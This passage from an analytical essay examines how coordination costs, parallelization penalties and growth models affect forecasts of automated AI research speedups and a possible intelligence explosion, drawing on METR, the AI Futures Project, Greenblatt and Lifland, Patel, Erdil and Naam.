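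A lab that runs mostly on agents also needs them to choose research directions and learn from experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the relevant milestone a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. An all-agent lab could reach this milestone and still lose much of its time to queues and conflicting changes, because it only has to outperform people working without AI. A real company would choose between agents alone and agents with people, so it might keep its people past that point.

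METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the share of AI R&D work that AI will do. Its median date for more than 99% automation was late 2032, though METR published the forecast in February, nine months before its assessment of Anthropic. Even at 99% automation, if the remaining 1% were coordination that nobody could speed up, Amdahl's law would limit the lab's overall speedup to 100 times.

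### A worked example

Suppose coordination takes 20% of a lab's time and agents make all the other work 20 times as fast. Both numbers are assumptions, though the 20-fold speedup is also Kokotajlo's threshold for coding. A 100-day project would still need 20 days of coordination, but the other 80 days of work would take only four.

| What happens to coordination | New length of the project | Speedup |
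|---|---|---|
| It takes twice as long | 40 + 4 = 44 days | 2.3 times |
| It takes as long as before | 20 + 4 = 24 days | 4.2 times |
| It becomes 5 times faster | 4 + 4 = 8 days | 12.5 times |
| It becomes 20 times faster | 1 + 4 = 5 days | 20 times |

If coordination speeds up as much as the other work, a twentyfold speedup measured on isolated tasks is a good estimate for the whole lab. If coordination takes as long as before, that estimate is almost five times too high, assuming the lab spends 20% of its time on coordination. The result depends heavily on that share. With coordination time unchanged, a lab that spends 5% of its time on it speeds up about 10 times, and one that spends 40% speeds up 2.3 times.

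A third possibility is that coordination gets faster only after the lab reorganizes. Suppose the lab runs 4.2 times as fast as before during a two-year reorganization, and 20 times as fast afterward. In those two years it would make about eight years of progress at the old pace, instead of the 40 it would have made at the higher speed. A forecaster who relied on isolated tasks would predict the eventual speed correctly but expect it two years too early.

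Someone who measured the lab during those two years could make the opposite mistake and conclude that 4.2 was the limit. The same problem affects METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, because a lab permanently held back by coordination would look much like one that hasn't reorganized yet. Data on how the lab spends its time would help tell them apart. In the example, coordination grows from 20% of the project's time to 83% if it doesn't get any faster. If coordination stayed near 20% at a real lab while everything else sped up, that would be good evidence for the optimists.

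### Work that becomes worthwhile

The example assumes that the lab keeps doing the same projects, but a sensible lab will do more of the kinds of work that agents make much easier. It could test a hundred settings where it used to test five, or reread all its old training logs for things it missed.

The computer scientist John Gustafson made this objection to Amdahl's law in 1988. People who get a faster parallel computer, he argued, usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Gustafson's law therefore holds the time fixed and asks how much more work gets done:

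speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

With p at 0.8 and s at 20, the overall speedup is 16.2. The lab still spends 20 of every 100 days on coordination, but it gets 20 times as much done in the other 80. This calculation works well for extra work that needs no extra coordination, such as reading old logs, but poorly for extra improvements to the core training run, because each improvement has to work with all the others.

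Most research is probably somewhere in between. The formula Kwa used to estimate how much faster coding raises a researcher's output covers the whole range:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall speedup, β is the share of time the accelerated work used to take, and g is how many times faster that work has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, the two kinds are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 2, the formula has the same form as Gustafson's law.

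Kwa tried a range of values because nobody knows the right one for AI research. Applied to the example, with coordination as the work that doesn't get faster, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup of the lab |
|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 4.2 times |
| 0.25 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 7.0 times |
| 1 | 11.0 times |
| 2 (form of Gustafson's law) | 16.2 times |

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) puts the elasticity between AI-written code and human review at 0.25, so extra code adds little without extra review. If coordination in a lab behaved the same way, Gustafson's reply would add only about a quarter to Amdahl's answer. Because the estimate concerns human reviewers, it supports the view that agents' output soon runs into the limits of a human organization, but it is much weaker evidence about a lab where agents also do the reviewing.

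### The parallelization penalty

Economists usually represent the difficulty of working together by assuming that progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, 100 times as many researchers would make 100 times as much progress. With λ at 0.7 they make 25 times as much, and with λ at 0.4 only 6.3 times as much, a shortfall called the parallelization penalty.

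The penalty covers more than coordination. Two teams may have the same idea, or newcomers may work on worse projects because the best ones are taken. Estimates from human organizations can also include the effects of hiring, because a company that grows quickly has to accept less suitable people and train them.

One AI researcher has made rough guesses at the size of these effects. AI companies have tripled their staff each year, but because of weaker hires and training, that is worth only about as much as doubling the staff at equal quality. Doubling the staff is worth about as much as making the existing staff 1.3 times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.38. If agents were no better than people at working together, λ would be the same. But a lab that tripled its agents would avoid the losses from hiring and training, so it would get a speedup of about 1.5 times instead of 1.3.

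It is much less clear whether λ would be the same for agents. It could be higher, because agents can share a complete record of their work, or lower, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. A critic of fast forecasts suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. Some of the penalty also comes from the work itself, such as the trials needed to show whether improvements conflict.

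The few experiments on teams of agents can't settle this. The research team in Gao and colleagues' experiment had nine agents, and extrapolating from that to 100,000 is a big leap. The formula may also be wrong for very large numbers of researchers, because N^λ keeps rising however many are added. If, as Trammell suggests, only a finite number could work productively at once, λ would eventually fall to zero.

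### Why faster agents differ from more agents

The parallelization penalty applies to the number of workers, so a lab can avoid it by making each worker faster. If every agent thinks ten times as fast, it also reads, writes and answers its colleagues ten times as fast, and there are no new colleagues to inform. The table shows how much a lab's labour could contribute to progress if nothing else, such as the time experiments take, limited progress.

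| How a lab gets 100 times the labour | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many agents | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 10 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 25 times | 50 times |
| The same number, each 100 times as fast | 100 times | 100 times |

A forecaster who counts faster thinking as extra workers could therefore make a forecast that is much too low, even if the λ estimated from human researchers is exactly right for agents. But faster agents still have to wait for experiments to finish, so the last row of the table greatly overstates what the lab would achieve.

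Labs can also run fewer agents at higher speed, a trade human organizations can hardly make. By one estimate, doubling a model's speed takes about four times as much computing power. The same computing power could instead run four times as many copies, which would contribute 4^λ times as much. The two options are equal when λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.4, the extra copies contribute only 1.7 times as much, so the lab should prefer speed. If λ is 0.7, they contribute 2.6 times as much, so it should prefer copies. A lab with severe coordination problems could partly avoid them by choosing speed.

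### The slow corporations

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland use three imaginary companies to argue that automated research would be much faster. All three have the same total computing power.

| Company | Workers | Time | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Similar to a future frontier lab |
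| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people.

SlowCorp would presumably get very little done. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. AutomatedCorp has the same advantage in time over NormalCorp that NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, and a larger advantage in numbers. So it should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that automation would barely speed up research has to explain why gaining so much labour would matter far less than losing it.

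One possible explanation is that today's labs happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful. To show why this would be a strange coincidence, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have only mediocre researchers. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that becoming as fast as us wouldn't help their research.

Another reply is that SlowCorp does badly partly because its organization isn't adapted to its conditions. Researchers today are used to training runs that last longer than a week, and they wouldn't know how to use 625,000 advanced chips each. A SlowCorp that had always had such short deadlines would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less. This weakens the argument that AutomatedCorp would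 be 20 times as fast, because part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change, not its lack of labour.

The same reply supports the idea of a delay. If SlowCorp would struggle because its methods were designed for a different balance of labour and computing, AutomatedCorp would presumably start with the wrong methods too. It would probably have an easier time fixing them, since it has 50 years of working time compared with SlowCorp's week.

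Greenblatt and Lifland partly assume that agents coordinate well, so they don't prove it. Their 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination, including sharing information with weaker models that can finish easy tasks sooner. Someone who doubts that agents would coordinate better should start with a lower speed.

The critic who worried about repeated insights also thought that the difficulty of managing and combining the work of many groups might grow faster than the number of groups, and expected a tenfold speedup instead of a 20-fold one. A defender of the argument replied that even with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest penalty the defender had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would help as much as making them about five times faster, on top of their 50-fold speed.

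With a λ of 0.7, the extra workers would be equivalent to making labour about 15 times faster, roughly three times the effect with a λ of 0.4. If progress rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation, the final speedup differs by a factor of about 1.8. A serious disagreement about coordination could therefore roughly halve or double the forecast, but it would take other disagreements to reduce it from a 20-fold speedup to almost none.

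### How the AI Futures Project models coordination

Lifland's group also has a much more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without needing people. The model calculates research effort in four main steps.

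1. The model combines human and AI labour on coding tasks into a single total.
2. It raises that total to a power of about 0.5, so twice as much coding labour is worth only about 1.4 times as much.
3. It combines the result with computing power for experiments. Too little of either limits what the other can achieve.
4. It multiplies the number of experiments by the quality of the lab's research taste.

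Coordination enters the model mainly through the power in the second step. The model uses the same power for people and agents, so it leaves out any advantage agents might have in coordinating, and one of its developers has agreed that separate penalties would be better. Because the penalty applies only to coding labour, the model also has no separate penalty for ten teams trying to combine ten improvements, and no period in which the lab reorganizes.

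Choosing between different teams' experiments is also coordination, but in this model it falls under research taste. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable without adding workers, so the parallelization penalty doesn't reduce the benefit. In the December 2025 version, whether AI's self-improvement kept accelerating depended largely on whether taste improved faster than ideas became harder to find. With the median settings, taste didn't improve fast enough. If taste alone had been improving, each doubling of research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings got faster.

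As coding labour becomes more plentiful, a lab in the model increasingly runs short of computing power for experiments. How much this shortage would hold back research is very uncertain. The developers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201 times. Replacing a λ of 0.5 with 0.7 is a fairly small change compared with that range. Lifland expected labs with plenty of labour to shift towards research that needs less computing power, but the model leaves out this shift.

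The August 2026 revision added the serial time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and colleagues also made adjustments by judgement. Halstead thought that real research has many more interacting stages than the model does, so in a quarter of simulations he required at least six months between full automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This is the nearest they come to a general allowance for bottlenecks like coordination. Their forecasts are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude delays that a government or lab chooses to impose.

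In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat diminishing returns to parallel labour as one of their main parameters. They convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which makes these diminishing returns more important than in a model based on research taste. But a few months into an intelligence explosion, AI researchers might have ideas that no number of human-level researchers could have in the same time, so there might be no equivalent number of workers.

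### What changed in November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. If progress had become 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

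Running the group's own model, but keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028.

These extrapolations include any slowdown that coordination already causes at Anthropic, at least where they start from the lab's measured progress. This is an advantage over extrapolating scores on isolated tasks. But they would miss a delay that becomes serious only at higher speeds, such as a backlog of improvements waiting for the core training run. The dates also span less than a year and a half, so if a lab needed a year to reorganize before it could do without human researchers, that would matter almost as much as the choice of method.

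The starting figure also affects the forecast. Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for Anthropic's extra computing power. If so, AI's contribution was below 1.45 times instead of 1.7. This dispute over computing power doesn't depend on how well Anthropic's researchers coordinate.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

In November, Patel also came to expect much faster progress. Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

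Patel's 2025 essay on automated firms relied on how well copies of an AI would work together, while the new argument relies on how easily a lab can check results. AI has been especially good at well-defined mathematical problems, where it combines persistence with knowledge from many fields. It has been slower to produce the new concepts and theories that mathematicians also want. Patel argues that AI labs care less about theory, so an AI that could only solve well-defined problems would be even more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

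The researcher Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that labs already have such measures, including how well a model predicts new text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. It also cites a study, which Patel helped fund, of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without experts from other fields, so it needs relatively little coordination with outsiders.

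Patel's argument works best for finding improvements. Agents could also use the same measures to test combinations of improvements, which partly answers the worry about the core training run, but they would still need enough computing power to do this at a realistic scale. So Patel's forecast can hold even if some coordination costs remain, but only if small trials are a fairly reliable guide to what happens in large models.

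### Where coordination is not the main disagreement

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped Patel develop the 2025 essay but expects a much slower transition. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

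Erdil traces most of the disagreement to the software-only singularity, the idea that better AI could keep accelerating AI research without more chips or much new real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not in the next few years, but Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies such confidence. An organization could coordinate perfectly and still run out of useful things to do with a fixed set of chips. So someone can expect AI-run companies to have big advantages in coordination without expecting them soon or thinking they would set off an intelligence explosion.

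Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is also sceptical of an explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that even if AI did all AI research, the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress, but thinks each further gain takes more resources because ideas get harder to find. Writing in September, before METR's assessment, Naam argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

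A simple growth model shows how much coordination could matter to Naam's argument. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and let β, which has a different meaning here than in Kwa's formula, measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

growth rate of S ∝ N^λ / S^β

If agents do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the lab run twice as many agents. N is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.4 leads to a slowdown and a λ of 0.7 to an explosion, so in principle coordination could determine which one happens.

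The strength of the loop in this model is λ/β. If Naam's measure behaves the same way, removing the parallelization penalty completely, by raising λ from 0.4 to 1, would make the loop 2.5 times stronger, well short of the 5 to 10 times that Naam thinks it needs. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments use, and including it would make the loop weaker. People who disagree with Naam therefore have to argue mainly about how fast ideas get harder to find.

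Full automation could speed up research a lot without an explosion. In another simple model, where computing power keeps growing at its current rate, software would improve 3 to 5 times as fast and AI as a whole 2 to 3 times as fast. Better coordination would raise these numbers, but it would change forecasts most for someone who already thought λ and β were nearly equal.
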